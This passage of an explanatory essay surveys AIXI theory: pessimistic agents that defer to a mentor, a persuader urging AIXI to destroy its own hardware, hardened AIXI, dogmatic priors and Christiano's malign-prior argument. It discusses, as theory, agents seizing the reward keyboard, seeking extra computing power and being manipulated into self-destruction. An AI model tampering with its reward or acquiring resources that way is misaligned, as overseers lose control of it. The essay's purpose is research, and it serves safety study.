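The pessimistic agent relies on the fact that safe behaviour can't rule out the doomed twin, just as one danger for AIXI was that safe behaviour could never rule out Paradise. Until $E$ happens, the twin predicts every percept exactly as well as the true environment does, so the ratio of their weights never changes. The true environment's weight might fall through bad luck, but the chance that it ever drops to a hundredth of its starting value is at most 1%. With a high enough $\beta$, the twin therefore probably stays in the set that the agent consults, and the worst result of causing $E$ stays at 0.

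$\beta$ may have to be very close to 1. If the twin starts with a weight of $2^{-20}$, a 99% guarantee requires $1-\beta$ to be about one in a hundred million. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor choose the actions for a while first, so that the agent learns a good deal about the true environment. If this raises the true environment's weight to one half, and the twin needs ten extra bits, $1-\beta$ can be about five in a million.

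This agent doesn't need to know what the anvil does or be given a definition of death or disaster. Unlike Mentee, it can also benefit from a mentor who simply never touches the release. As $\beta$ approaches 1, so does the probability that the agent never takes an action the mentor would never take, provided that a computation of limited difficulty can identify such actions.

The persuader's usual methods work badly here. Promising paradise doesn't help, because the agent judges the anvil by its worst result, and the persuader's record of honesty can't rule out the twin. If he credibly threatens to cut off all reward unless the agent destroys itself, refusing may also have a worst result of 0. The agent then hands the decision to the mentor, so the persuader would have to convince the mentor instead.

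Cohen and Hutter also argue informally that a pessimistic agent would have less reason to experiment with its reward. The agent might not know whether its reward depends on satisfying the operators or on which keys someone presses. An ordinary Bayesian agent could gain by taking over the keyboard to find out, but a pessimistic agent expects no more reward from doing so than the less favourable hypothesis predicts. Similarly, it might stay away from the cliff edge after hearing that the trainer had left, as long as it still considered it plausible that the edge itself lowers the reward. Cohen and Hutter stress that they haven't settled the matter.

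The safety theorem has demanding assumptions. The true environment must be among the agent's hypotheses, which is doubtful for a world that contains the agent's own hardware. The event must also be recognisable within the computational limits that define the hypotheses. The theorem doesn't prevent the mentor from causing a disaster, and once an event has happened, it no longer protects against a repetition. For example, if the mentor has already moved the agent between machines, being moved again is not unprecedented. A move after which nobody switches on the copy is still unprecedented, but it takes more bits to describe and so requires a higher $\beta$.

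In the forum version of *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen writes that the agent is "definitely not tractable" and might never become much better than a human if it is pessimistic enough to be safe. A commenter found it odd that a conservative agent would not take extreme action even in extreme circumstances. For example, if nobody has ever rammed an asteroid, a sufficiently pessimistic version of V_V's spaceship pilot probably won't do it either, so the mentor would have to take the controls.

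### Experiments nobody seems to have run

Researchers have built programs that approximate AIXI. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) calls practical approximations a key area of interest and cites 2011 work by Veness and colleagues. But no published experiment seems to test whether such a program would damage or protect the machine it runs on. Recent work on the question is theoretical. Wyeth and Hutter prove results about a version of AIXI that predicts its own actions as well as its percepts, but they don't know whether it would learn to behave well in reasonable environments. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) still describes this family of algorithms as impractical.

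The traps in Mentee's grid test only lowered the reward, and nothing on the grid could damage the program that was choosing the moves.

In one forum discussion, an exasperated commenter asked whether he had to download an AIXI approximation, run it on a university server with access to the whole machine, and show logs of it misbehaving. Someone replied that this was possible, but the outcome was uncertain. A modern computer is far more complicated than the environments these programs usually run in, and random actions may not be enough to break one. Someone else noted that a virtual machine would make the test safe, and another participant was still waiting for evidence that the program would do anything destructive while pursuing a harmless goal.

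A commenter on Bensinger's dialogue suggested testing AIXI in something like Core War, a game in which programs share a computer's memory and try to overwrite each other, and predicted that it would kill itself fairly quickly. Nobody in either discussion reported running the test. A program that wiped its own memory in its first minutes might only be inexperienced. To test Bensinger's claim, experimenters would have to let the program see other programs crash many times before giving it write access to its own memory.

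## Whether AIXI can learn that its choices depend on its hardware

Trainers can make AIXI cautious without teaching it why an anvil is dangerous. To understand the danger, AIXI must learn that its processor controls its hand, so if an anvil crushed the processor, the hand would no longer do what AIXI chooses. An agent that knew this would have a reason to refuse the persuader even when no trainer was watching. Critics give two incompatible reasons why AIXI would never learn this. Some expect it to take its control over the world for granted, while another expects it to conclude that it has no control at all.

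### Actions inserted from outside the world

One participant in an old forum debate imagined AIXI running on a robot in a universe that a short program $P$ computes. AIXI's best hypothesis would be $P$ plus two pieces of code. One overrides the laws of physics at the robot's output ports and puts AIXI's chosen action there. The other reads AIXI's percepts from the input ports. This hypothesis predicts that AIXI will go on acting and perceiving as before if something destroys the processor but spares the ports.

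The persuader should therefore ask AIXI to melt only its processor and leave the ports alone. AIXI expects to lose nothing by this, so a reward of 0.001 is enough to persuade it. If he instead asks for a direct hit on the whole machine, the code that reads the percepts may return zeros or nothing at all, as with the crushed memory register.

A commenter in another thread thought that AIXI might do this without a bribe. Under such a hypothesis, the processor is a useless part that draws power, gives off heat and could short-circuit the ports, so AIXI would carefully remove it. A persuader would only have to mention how much electricity the processor uses. Someone replied that no program can predict its own output before computing it, so a sensible agent will treat part of itself as a black box and leave it alone. The commenter answered that this protects the box only until the agent looks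 inside and works out what the parts do, which would mean that studying its own hardware makes AIXI easier to persuade.

The defender in the first debate expected such study to have the opposite effect. Once AIXI had learned enough about how similar machines work, its simplest hypothesis would be that ordinary physics produces its actions, because overriding physics at the ports takes extra code. AIXI would then expect a wrecked machine to have no further effect on the world. His opponent replied that a program that computes AIXI's actions from physics and ignores the ones AIXI chooses gives every choice the same value. Such a program can't count for or against the anvil, however probable it is.

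### An agent that thinks its choices do nothing

*AIXI and Existential Despair*, by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, describes a physical approximation of AIXI in an indestructible box with an input wire and an output wire. The agent has learned the laws of its universe and considers two models. In Model 1, its choices set the signal on the output wire, and physics governs everything else. In Model 2, physics governs everything, and its choices make no difference. Both predict perfectly, because the physical universe contains the computer that makes the choices. But Model 1 needs about 10,000 extra bits to specify where the choices enter the world, so Model 2 has $2^{10000}$ times the weight of Model 1.

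Since Model 2 gives every action the same value, less probable models determine what the agent does. Model 1 would produce sensible behaviour, but many strange models are shorter. In Christiano's deliberately silly Model 3, the agent's output has no effect unless the agent sends one particular 19-bit string, which brings a large reward. Describing that string takes far fewer than 10,000 bits, so the agent sends it. When no reward comes, the agent tries another string.

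A despairing agent would be very easy to persuade, because it expects to get 0.8 whatever it does. Even a one-in-a-billion hypothesis that pulling the release brings extra reward can be enough to make it pull. The agent discussed earlier, whose life was also worth 0.8, was hard to persuade because it had that 0.8 to lose. One of Christiano's commenters expected such hypotheses to cancel out, since for every program that adds reward after some output, another subtracts the same amount. That may be true of an output nobody has mentioned, but after a speech in favour of pulling the release, a program in which the speech comes true is probably shorter than one in which the exact opposite happens, and so gets more weight.

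Christiano's argument is about approximations of AIXI. It fails for AIXI itself because Model 2 has to compute the agent's choices, and no program on AIXI's list can do that exactly. Christiano grants that an approximation can't fully simulate itself either. It has time to check Model 1's prediction for the output wire at almost every step, but only a few of Model 2's predictions. He thinks this limit might save the agent but that relying on it would be unwise. People can't simulate their own brains, but many still believe that physics governs what they do. An agent that could watch its own circuits would find that belief harder to avoid.

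How long the despair lasts depends on how well physics predicts the agent's choices. Suppose the agent sees its arm on camera, and its best physical program gives each movement a probability of 0.9. Model 1 receives the choice as an input and predicts every movement with certainty. The physical program then loses about 0.15 bits per step relative to Model 1, so its lead of 10,000 bits disappears after about 66,000 steps, or 18 hours at one step per second. If the physical program instead gives each movement a probability of 0.99, its lead lasts about 690,000 steps, or eight days.

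In a comment on Christiano's essay, Wyeth objected that AIXI's programs receive its actions as input, so they need no bits to explain them. This only partly answers the essay, because Model 1 must still specify where in the world those actions go. Wyeth also expects AIXI to ignore the possibility that its environment computes its actions, since that possibility adds the same amount to the value of every choice.

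### The friend in the armchair

Wyeth's own proposal starts from a gap in AIXI's definition. The definition determines what AIXI does after any history it could have produced itself, but not after an off-policy history, which contains an action AIXI wouldn't have chosen. Damaged hardware can produce such histories. If an electrode in the processor makes the robot press the wrong button, the action carried out, $a'$, differs from the action AIXI computed, $a$. This is called action corruption, and a function $f$ describes it by giving the probability of each possible $a'$ given $a$ and the history so far.

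The usual extension of AIXI records the actions the robot carried out and looks for the best plan from there. Wyeth compares this to watching from an armchair while a dumb friend plays a video game badly, then taking over the controller. The friend's mistakes aren't evidence about the rules of the game. Similarly, AIXI learns nothing about electrodes, because its history shows the wrong button followed by the usual result of pressing it, which any of its ordinary hypotheses can explain.

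Wyeth and Hutter's revised version ignores the recorded actions. It keeps the percepts and works out, from the first step onwards, what AIXI would have done:

$$a^*_t = \pi(a^*_1e_1\ldots a^*_{t-1}e_{t-1}).$$

Here $\pi$ is AIXI's policy, with a fixed rule for breaking ties, and $e_1$ to $e_{t-1}$ are the percepts the agent actually received. The revised agent then acts as AIXI would if its history consisted of the recomputed actions and the real percepts. Recomputing the actions multiplies the computing time by roughly $t$ by step $t$, but it doesn't make the agent's choices any less computable in principle. Wyeth suggests that human memory may work similarly. People remember percepts, such as seeing and feeling their hands move, and may reconstruct their decisions afterwards. He doesn't claim this argument is rigorous.

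### A robot in a radioactive room

Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, calls the revised agent hardened AIXI, by analogy with radiation-hardened electronics. He gives an example, suggested by Samuel Alexander, of a robot cleaning up a nuclear disaster site. In some rooms, radiation flips bits in the robot's processor and makes it misbehave.

Suppose such a robot has four steps. Work in the corridor earns 0.3 per step. Entering a contaminated room earns nothing, but cleaning it on the next step earns 1, after which the robot returns to the corridor. AIXI considers two hypotheses. Under Control, which has a weight of 0.9, the robot always does what AIXI chooses. Under Radiation, which has a weight of 0.1 and is the true hypothesis, the robot drops its tool whenever it tries to do anything in the room, and it earns 0.

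| Step | AIXI computes | The robot does | Percept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | enter | enter | contaminated room, reward 0 |
| 2 | clean | drop the tool | tool on the floor, reward 0 |
| 3, usual extension | enter | enter | contaminated room, reward 0 |
| 3, hardened AIXI | work in the corridor | work in the corridor | corridor, reward 0.3 |

Under the usual extension, the history at step 3 contains the actions "enter" and "drop the tool". Both hypotheses predict a tool on the floor after those actions, so their weights are still 0.9 and 0.1. Going back in is worth 0.9, while two steps in the corridor are worth 0.6. AIXI therefore goes back in, planning to clean properly this time, and would keep going back if it had a longer life.

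Hardened AIXI works with the actions "enter" and "clean". Control gave probability 0 to a tool being on the floor after "clean", so Radiation now has all the weight. Hardened AIXI has learned this from one corrupted action, while the usual extension would not learn it from a thousand. Going back in is worth nothing, so hardened AIXI stays in the corridor.

### What the theorem proves

Wyeth proves a general version of this result. Let $\mu$ be the real environment, in which the percepts depend on the actions carried out. Let $\mu_f$ be an imaginary game whose rules include the corruption:

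$$\mu_f(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})=\sum_{a'_{1:t}}\mu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a'_{1:t})\prod_{i=1}^{t}f(a'_i\mid a'_{<i}a_i,\,e_{<i}).$$

The left side is the probability of the percepts $e_1$ to $e_t$ if the agent chooses the actions $a_1$ to $a_t$. The sum covers everything the hardware might do instead. If $\pi_{\text{off}}$ stands for hardened AIXI, and $f\circ\pi_{\text{off}}$ for hardened AIXI with its actions corrupted by $f$, the theorem is

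$$\sum_{a'_{1:t}}\mu^{f\circ\pi_{\text{off}}}(a'e_{1:t})=\mu_f^{\pi}(a^*e_{1:t}).$$

On the left, hardened AIXI acts in the real environment while $f$ corrupts its actions. On the right, ordinary AIXI plays the imaginary game without interference. Each sequence of percepts has the same probability in both cases, so both agents have the same expected reward. In the robot's imaginary game, choosing "clean" in the contaminated room drops the tool, and AIXI can learn that rule like any other. A corollary covers an agent that can see its own actions, for example in a mirror.

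Wyeth takes this to mean that hardened AIXI deals optimally with any corruption a program can describe. "Optimally" means as well as AIXI would do in the imaginary game, and the theorem doesn't show how well that is. If AIXI would drop the anvil in that game, hardened AIXI will drop it in reality. The imaginary game also has its own versions of Fatal and Paradise, which AIXI can't tell apart until it pulls the release. The theorem also doesn't cover damage to the stored percepts or to the recomputation itself. If a magnet changes what hardened AIXI remembers seeing, the agent will work out the wrong past actions.

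### From harmless tampering to the anvil

Wyeth applies the theorem to the anvil by imagining engineers who delay giving AIXI powerful equipment. They first let it study the outside world, and they tamper with its processor without doing lasting damage. A current through one chip might make the hand go left when the recomputed action was to go right, and cooling another chip might make the hand freeze. AIXI sees all this on camera. A program that already simulates the physics of the laboratory needs little extra code to simulate the chips as well, so it gains weight as the experiments continue. When AIXI considers the anvil, the same program predicts that crushing the chips could interfere with the hand permanently, perhaps with a reward of 0 from then on. AIXI therefore refuses to pull the release.

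Hardened AIXI reaches this conclusion without believing that its choices depend on its processor. In its model, it keeps choosing perfectly after the anvil falls, but its choices no longer affect the hand.

Wyeth argues that the best program predicts the hand's movements from AIXI's choices most of the time, and from the physics of the chips when someone interferes. The chips also determine what the hand does when nobody is tampering with them, so Christiano's despair might seem to return. Wyeth answers that AIXI's choices are very hard to predict from physics, while the recomputed choices match the hand's movements exactly in normal conditions.

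Only the equivalence and its corollary are proved. Wyeth argues informally that the physics of the chips has a short description, and that AIXI would apply what it learns from harmless experiments to a falling anvil. He says this argument is well-founded only if someone has built a very good approximation of AIXI.

A real machine would only approximate AIXI's choices, and its approximations would improve as it gained computing power. When it recomputed its past with better methods, it would find many old actions that it would no longer choose, and it might mistake these errors for interference. Wyeth thinks some agents that approximate AIXI could conclude that more computing power reduces corruption, and might therefore seek it. He couldn't prove this, because the approximations may not converge in a stable way. A commenter added that such an agent could easily predict the effects of losing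 computing power, but not what a much smarter version of itself would do. Wyeth agreed that this was an open question.

He also concedes that hardened AIXI can learn about its hardware only by seeing its performance suffer, and perhaps not from the existence of computers alone. If so, an agent whose engineers had never tampered with it could read about processors for years without applying any of it to itself.

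### "An anvil is different"

A persuader can accept everything hardened AIXI has learned from these experiments, including that currents and magnets spoil its actions. He can then argue that they disturb a machine that is still running, whereas an anvil would destroy the machine.

Whether this works depends on the experiments. If the engineers used only magnets, AIXI's shortest rule may be that the hand disobeys while a strong magnetic field surrounds the processor. An anvil creates no such field, so the rule predicts that a hand across the room will still obey after the anvil has crushed the processor, and AIXI has no reason to reject the persuader's claim.

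Suppose instead that the processor has ten circuit boards and the engineers disable up to three of them. The hand disobeys 10% of the time with one board disabled, 20% with two, and 30% with three. Under the simplest rule that fits, the hand always disobeys once all ten are disabled. The persuader is right only if control returns when the last board fails. If that exception takes ten extra bits to describe, AIXI gives it a probability of about one in a thousand. Even the agent whose life is worth 0.02 would refuse if it expected no reward should the persuader be wrong.

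The engineers also need to make some of the damage permanent, for example by never repairing one unimportant board. Otherwise the persuader can point out that every disturbance so far was temporary, as he could with the trainer's brief punishments.

Bensinger's objection that AIXI can't foresee itself choosing badly still applies to hardened AIXI. But to refuse to drop the anvil on itself, it only has to expect that losing control of its hand will reduce its reward enough.

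The persuader can try to convince AIXI that losing control of the hand would barely reduce its reward. Suppose AIXI earns 0.8 per step while it controls the hand, and expects 0.5 per step from a hand that moves at random, because the laboratory staff do most of the work. If it expects percepts and rewards to continue after the anvil, it expects to lose only 0.3 per step. A promise of 0.9 per step would then persuade it if it thought the promise more than 75% likely to be true. An agent that expected no reward after the anvil unless the promise was true would need to be about 89% sure. If the staff did all the work and AIXI expected 0.8 per step either way, a promise of even slightly more would be enough.

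If rewards are never negative, a persuader would weaken his case by admitting that AIXI's percepts would also stop, which Martin and colleagues count as death.

### Agents that predict their own actions

Hardened AIXI still plans as if it will make the best choice at every later step. In 2023, Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, defined an agent called Self-AIXI that predicts its later choices instead. It keeps one mixture of environments and another of policies it might be following, and it updates the second mixture on its own actions. After a history $h$, it chooses

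$$\pi_S(h)=\arg\max_a\sum_{\pi}\omega(\pi\mid h)\sum_{\nu}w(\nu\mid h)\,Q^{\pi}_{\nu}(h,a).$$

$Q^{\pi}_{\nu}(h,a)$ is the expected future reward from taking action $a$ now in environment $\nu$ and following policy $\pi$ afterwards. The weights $\omega$ and $w$ are the agent's current beliefs about its policy and its environment. Self-AIXI drops the $\max$ operators for later steps that critics of AIXI objected to. If it has often behaved badly near a magnet, it can predict that it will do so again.

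Catt and colleagues designed Self-AIXI to replace AIXI's exhaustive planning with learning. They prove that its expected reward approaches AIXI's, provided that its own policy is among those it considers and that it meets a condition they call "sensible off-policy". If AIXI would drop the anvil, this result gives no reason to think Self-AIXI wouldn't. Wyeth also thinks the off-policy condition comes close to assuming the result.

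He illustrates the difficulty with an agent that wants to get from one island to another. It is an excellent swimmer, but once in the water it could choose to sink. Suppose crossing is worth 1, staying put 0.6 and drowning 0. If the agent gives itself only a 50% chance of choosing to swim, it stays put and never finds out that it would have swum. AIXI would jump in because it trusts its later choices, but that trust also prevents it from predicting that damage will make it choose badly. The swimmer's self-doubt might protect it from a persuader whose plan requires several sensible decisions later, but it wouldn't help against one who wants it to drop an anvil on itself, because that takes only one decision.

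Catt and colleagues give no example of a class of policies that contains Self-AIXI's own, but reflective oracles can provide one. A reflective oracle answers questions about what programs will probably do, including programs that use the same oracle. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether it will print 1 with a probability above one half, then prints 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. The oracle avoids the contradiction by answering at random, so that the program prints 1 exactly half the time. An agent with access to the oracle can therefore include itself among its hypotheses, which AIXI can't do.

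Wyeth and Hutter think highly of reflective AIXI, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute built using reflective oracles. A computer can approximate at least one of these oracles ever more closely, so a program could give provisional choices that improve the longer it runs. But the agent itself still needs unlimited computing power, and different oracles give different versions of it. Even if it could model its own choices exactly, it couldn't learn from that model what rewards would follow dropping an anvil on its hardware.

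Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring went further and treated the agent as bits on the tape of the machine that computes its universe. Destroying the agent then means overwriting those bits. Wyeth and Hutter accept that this approach seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but they doubt it is a useful theory of intelligence because it assumes so little about the agent.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* uses reflective oracles for agents whose hypotheses are whole universes that include the agent. Self-AIXI learns about its policy and its environment separately, but these agents can use evidence about one to learn about the other. If a similar machine loses control of its arm when its circuit boards fail, that is evidence about what would happen to the agent's own arm if its boards failed. The universal prior favours such inferences because one description that covers two similar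 machines is shorter than two separate ones. This would strengthen matheist's experiment with the twins and the anvil. However, the paper's main theorems are about how well these agents predict one another and what behaviour they settle into together, not whether they preserve their hardware.

A persuader can also exploit an agent that treats its own action as evidence. In the joint AIXI that Wyeth and Hutter study, a hypothesis gains weight if it predicted the action the agent is considering. Suppose Fatal starts with eight times the weight of Paradise, as in the earlier laboratory example. Fatal gives a 1% probability that the agent will pull the release, and Paradise gives 90%. When the agent considers pulling it, Fatal's weight becomes 8 × 0.01 = 0.08 and Paradise's becomes 1 × 0.9 = 0.9, so Paradise now has a probability of about 92%. With ten steps left, pulling the release seems to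 be worth 9.2, compared with 6 for safe work, so the agent pulls it. The persuader could encourage this by saying that an agent like this one would pull the release only if it had good reason to.

An accurate self-model would prevent the mistake. The agent has seen the same history under both hypotheses, so it would make the same choice under both, and that choice can't be evidence for either. But Joint AIXI isn't guaranteed to learn such a model. Wyeth and Hutter show that its predictions can fail even in a game where each percept simply copies the action before it, if an adversary chooses the actions. A normalised version does learn deterministic games, whatever the actions.

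Wyeth later combined joint prediction with reflective oracles in an agent he calls self-reflective AIXI. He argues that its estimates of what its actions are worth become accurate when the hardware has at least some fixed chance of carrying out any action at any step, whatever the agent chose. If pulling the release is one of those actions, the hardware will almost certainly do it eventually, so the agent would be no safer than the asymptotically optimal agents described earlier.

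Wyeth also published a theorem that self-reflective AIXI does almost as well as possible in a deterministic environment if it trusts itself enough to follow its own policy. He has since marked the theorem as broken, because the agent can underestimate the value of actions it doesn't take. A special kind of reflective oracle might repair the proof, but he doubts that the theorem is true as stated.

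## How the choice of prior can decide the outcome

In several of the examples so far, a difference of a few bits in program length decided what AIXI did. AIXI leaves the release alone if Fatal is three bits shorter than Paradise, and pulls it if Fatal is three bits longer. But a program's length depends on the language it is written in. In AIXI's formula, the universal Turing machine $U$ serves as that language, and Hutter's definition leaves the choice of machine open.

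The choice of prior matters little for a predictor. One universal machine can run another's programs if it first reads an interpreter for them. If the interpreter takes 200 bits, no program needs more than 200 extra bits. By the bound given earlier, the total prediction error then grows by at most about 139, however long the data. This kind of result is called an invariance theorem.

Data eventually correct a predictor's bad prior, but a bad prior can keep AIXI from ever taking the actions that would correct it. No known theorem guarantees that AIXI's behaviour will recover from a bad prior, and Leike and Hutter (2015) argue in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that there can't be one.

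AIXI might make opposite choices about the anvil under two ordinary programming languages. If only one has a built-in command for ending all output, the difference in length between Fatal and Paradise could change by six bits. Six bits add only about 4 to the bound on total prediction error, but they are enough to reverse AIXI's choice.

Leike and Hutter's first example of a bad prior is the indifference prior, for an agent that lives for $m$ steps and has two actions, 0 and 1. The prior is based on a machine whose programs all begin with $m$ arbitrary bits. At each step the machine compares the agent's action with the next of these bits and passes on to the rest of the program only whether they match. Both actions therefore have the same expected future reward after any history, so no speech can make one better than the other, and whether AIXI pulls the release depends on the rule for breaking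 ties. But this machine is plainly odd, because its shortest program is longer than $m$ bits, so an agent that lives for a million steps would need over a million bits for its simplest hypothesis.

### The dogmatic prior

Their second example needs no such padding. Take any computable policy $\pi$, however foolish, and call the ordinary universal mixture $\xi$. Leike and Hutter add an environment $\nu$ that gives the same percepts as $\xi$ for as long as the agent follows $\pi$. If the agent ever departs from $\pi$, $\nu$ sends it to "hell", where the reward is 0 forever. The new prior combines the two:

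$$\xi' = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small positive number. This still counts as a universal prior, because every environment keeps some weight. Leike and Hutter call it dogmatic because fear of hell makes AIXI conform to $\pi$ as if to an ideology.

Let $V^\pi_\xi(h)$ be the value, from 0 to 1, that the ordinary prior gives to continuing with $\pi$ after the history $h$. The theorem covers every history in which AIXI has followed $\pi$ so far. If

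$$V^\pi_\xi(h) > \varepsilon,$$

then the action $\pi$ prescribes is the only optimal one under the new prior.

As with Fatal and Paradise, AIXI cannot distinguish $\nu$ from $\xi$ while it obeys, so the posterior weight of $\nu$ stays at $1/(1+\varepsilon)$, or about 99% when $\varepsilon = 0.01$. If AIXI disobeys, it expects 0 under $\nu$ and at most 1 under $\xi$, so disobedience is worth at most $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$, which is less than $\varepsilon$. Obedience is worth $V^\pi_\xi(h)$, which is more than $\varepsilon$. A longer or richer education doesn't change this calculation unless it lowers the value of obeying.

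The proof treats the mixture $\xi$ as one of the environments. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* extends the theorem to classes that don't contain their own mixture, by making the zero-reward twins described earlier far more probable than the environments they copy.

### Does the agent still obey at the fatal step?

Let $\pi$ be "work sensibly until step 100, then pull the release". Trainers who watched the first 99 steps would see nothing wrong. But at step 100, the theorem's condition seems like it should fail. If expected reward under the ordinary prior is zero after the anvil falls, obeying $\pi$ is worth almost nothing, and AIXI has little to lose by disobeying.

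Whether the dogmatic agent disobeys depends on $\varepsilon$, the small weight it still gives to the ordinary prior $\xi$. In these examples, a life of safe work is worth 0.8 under $\xi$. The dogmatic agent values it at only $0.8\varepsilon$, because under $\nu$ refusing leads to hell, which adds no value.

| What the ordinary prior expects after the anvil | $\varepsilon$ | Value of pulling | Value of refusing | Choice |
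|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost nothing | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.0079 | refuse |
| Almost nothing | 0.0005 | 0.001 | 0.0004 | pull |
| Rewards continue | 0.01 | 0.3 | 0.0079 | pull |

In the first row, the agent's expectation of death saves it. In the second, the designers have chosen a smaller $\varepsilon$, and the agent pulls the release even though it expects a value of only 0.001. The designers can always choose a small enough $\varepsilon$, because AIXI never expects exactly 0 from obeying, even at a fatal step. Only finitely many histories fit into a given number of steps, so the value of obeying has a minimum across them, and $\varepsilon$ can be set below it. Leike and Hutter conclude that for an agent with a finite lifetime, every policy is the only optimal one under some universal prior. An agent that discounts its rewards and has no final step will obey for as many steps as the designers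 choose.

The third row covers Zarncke's fraudster. An agent that already expects rewards to continue meets the condition easily, so the designers hardly need to tune $\varepsilon$.

A prior could make AIXI expect hell unless it follows a variant of $\pi$ that pulls the release whenever someone speaks a certain sentence. AIXI would then pull the release on hearing that sentence, even if it were gibberish. An onlooker who didn't know the prior might think the speaker was very persuasive.

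Requiring short interpreters between any acceptable machine and some standard one may not exclude such machines. With $\varepsilon = 0.0005$, the dogmatic machine needs an interpreter of at most 11 bits to run the standard machine's programs. The interpreter in the other direction must also describe $\pi$ and $\varepsilon$, which takes few bits if both are simple. Someone would still have to choose the standard machine. In 2010, Markus Müller tried to identify natural machines by how easily they simulate one another, but the probability distribution he was looking for turned out not to exist.

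AIXI's older optimality theorems don't help either. One shows that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in some. But Leike and Hutter prove that every policy, including one that drops the anvil on the first day, is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments, because for any policy there is an environment that rewards it and punishes other policies.

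### An agent that refuses every argument

The same construction can protect AIXI. Suppose hell follows only if AIXI pulls the release, whatever else it does, and the ordinary prior keeps 1% of the weight. Pulling the release is then worth at most 0.01, so AIXI refuses as long as it expects more than that from leaving the anvil alone. No speech can raise that limit, because hell and the ordinary prior give every speech the same probability, so hearing one doesn't change their weights.

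The dogmatic agent also refuses when it ought to accept. Engineers might build AIXI a better machine, ask it to crush the old one, and switch on the new one as soon as the old one is gone. Even if the ordinary prior gave probability 1 to this raising the value of its life from 0.8 to 1, the dogmatic agent would value the offer at 0.01. With the dogmatic prior, V_V's spaceship pilot would let the asteroid hit the Earth, even if its trainers had found a way to reward the pilot for ramming it. A commenter on the forum essay *Versions of AIXI can be arbitrarily stupid* wrote that people with such a prior would be unlikely to experiment with suicide, but just as unlikely to leave a religion or break a frightening taboo.

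### Would an ordinary programming language be safe?

Armstrong wrote that essay to bring Leike and Hutter's result to a wider audience. In his example, AIXI may be in Heaven or in Hell. It keeps outputting 0 for a tiny reward, even if it is in Heaven, because any other output would be disastrous in Hell. One reader objected that in the real world the agent would soon notice that its rewards didn't match Hell's, and proposed an agent that outputs "I am stupid" for a very long time. In this version, Hell matches the ordinary prior exactly until the agent outputs something else. Punishing the agent might eventually make it stop, by pushing the value of obedience below $\varepsilon$. But if $\varepsilon$ is small enough, an occasional stray reward from a cosmic ray could keep it obedient. Armstrong agreed that this example was more general.

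He suggested that picking an ordinary language such as C++, "without adding any specific weirdness", should avoid the trouble, but said nobody knew. Another participant shared that instinct, and Armstrong replied that it wasn't a proof. A third participant thought the problem was worse, because Leike and Hutter also show that any given AIXI does terribly under some mixture of environments. That result concerns worlds built to defeat the agent, so it is little evidence about whether choosing C++ would cause the trouble. A persuader can't choose the laws of physics, but he can find out which language the designers used and look for claims that are unusually short in it.

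An everyday programming language seems unlikely to give 99% of the weight to a hell beside one particular lever. But AIXI could drop an anvil on itself under a much less extreme prior. A bias of three bits was enough in the laboratory example, and nobody has shown which way C++ is biased.

The same discussion considered a learning phase in which operators override the agent's controls and force it to try various outputs, so that it learns hell isn't there. This would fix the agent that says "I am stupid". The objection was that a prior might also favour a world just like ours except that wonderful things happen if someone blows up the Sun, and no training phase can test that. Operators also can't test dropping an anvil on the agent's only machine. Armstrong wanted to find the minimum rate of exploration an agent needs. His critic replied with two theories of physics that fit all the evidence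 so far, and an experiment that would decide between them but would destroy the universe if the first were true. Whether to run it depends on how probable the first theory is, and that depends on the prior.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* still lists the dogmatic prior as a limit on AIXI, and suggests reducing the problem with exploration such as Thompson sampling. A Thompson sampler draws one hypothesis at random from its posterior, acts for a while as if it were true, and then draws again. In the laboratory example where Fatal has eight times the weight of Paradise, it would draw Paradise one time in nine and pull the release. The chance that it would not pull the release in 20 draws is below 10%.

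### Persuasion from inside the prior

In all these cases the bias in the prior comes from a designer or from bad luck with the language. Christiano has argued that intelligent beings inside AIXI's own hypotheses might introduce it. The sceptical essay *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* dates his argument to a 2016 blog post.

A short program can describe a universe with simple laws. If the program runs long enough, life may evolve in that universe and spread. The inhabitants might work out that agents elsewhere make decisions with the universal prior, and that this prior includes the program that describes their own universe. They could then try to make their program print the percepts such an agent receives. While they succeed, their program keeps its weight and less accurate programs lose theirs. When the agent reaches a decision the inhabitants care about, they change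 what the program prints next.

Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*, calls the agent's universe Predictoria and the manipulators' universe Adversaria. A program that models Predictoria directly has to specify its laws and the place the percepts come from. The universal prior doesn't favour a robot's camera over the inside of a star or a cloud of dust. The people of Adversaria care only about places where someone makes decisions, so their program needs very few extra bits to specify the place. If this saves more bits than it takes to specify Adversaria, the manipulators' program is shorter, and a program ten bits shorter gets about 1,000 times the weight. Wyeth, who once rejected the argument and is now partly persuaded, can't tell which program is shorter. He attributes the weakness to the prior's Cartesian structure.

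If Christiano is right, Paradise may take fewer bits to describe than it seemed. Earlier examples assumed that an exception in which AIXI's destruction leads to reward adds about ten bits to the program. In Adversaria, the program doesn't have to include the exception, because the inhabitants decide to make it. The program must still specify when they intervene, but a moment that stands out in AIXI's history takes few bits to describe.

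AIXI would predict a large reward for pulling the release without hearing any argument from these beings. A commenter on Wyeth's essay pointed out that an agent can't decide to ignore such predictions on the grounds that its beliefs are adversarial, since its suspicion would be another belief.

Critics have attacked almost every step. One objected that the inhabitants of a program can't know which change in their world would alter which percept, because the machine writes its output on a separate tape that nothing in their world can read. The usual answer is that they could guess. A comment in *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like* describes how our own civilisation might do this. If it lasted an immensely long time, spread through the universe and found that the universe's physics was extremely simple in one particular model of computation, it could look for the simplest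 ways to read data out of such a universe and try to control those places.

*Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* discusses another objection, that the manipulators must understand the prior well enough to control it while using much less computing power than it takes to use the prior. A defender replied that such large gaps in computing power are common, because algorithms for the same problem often differ enormously in efficiency. For exact AIXI the gap is infinite, and the manipulators could only approximate what it will believe.

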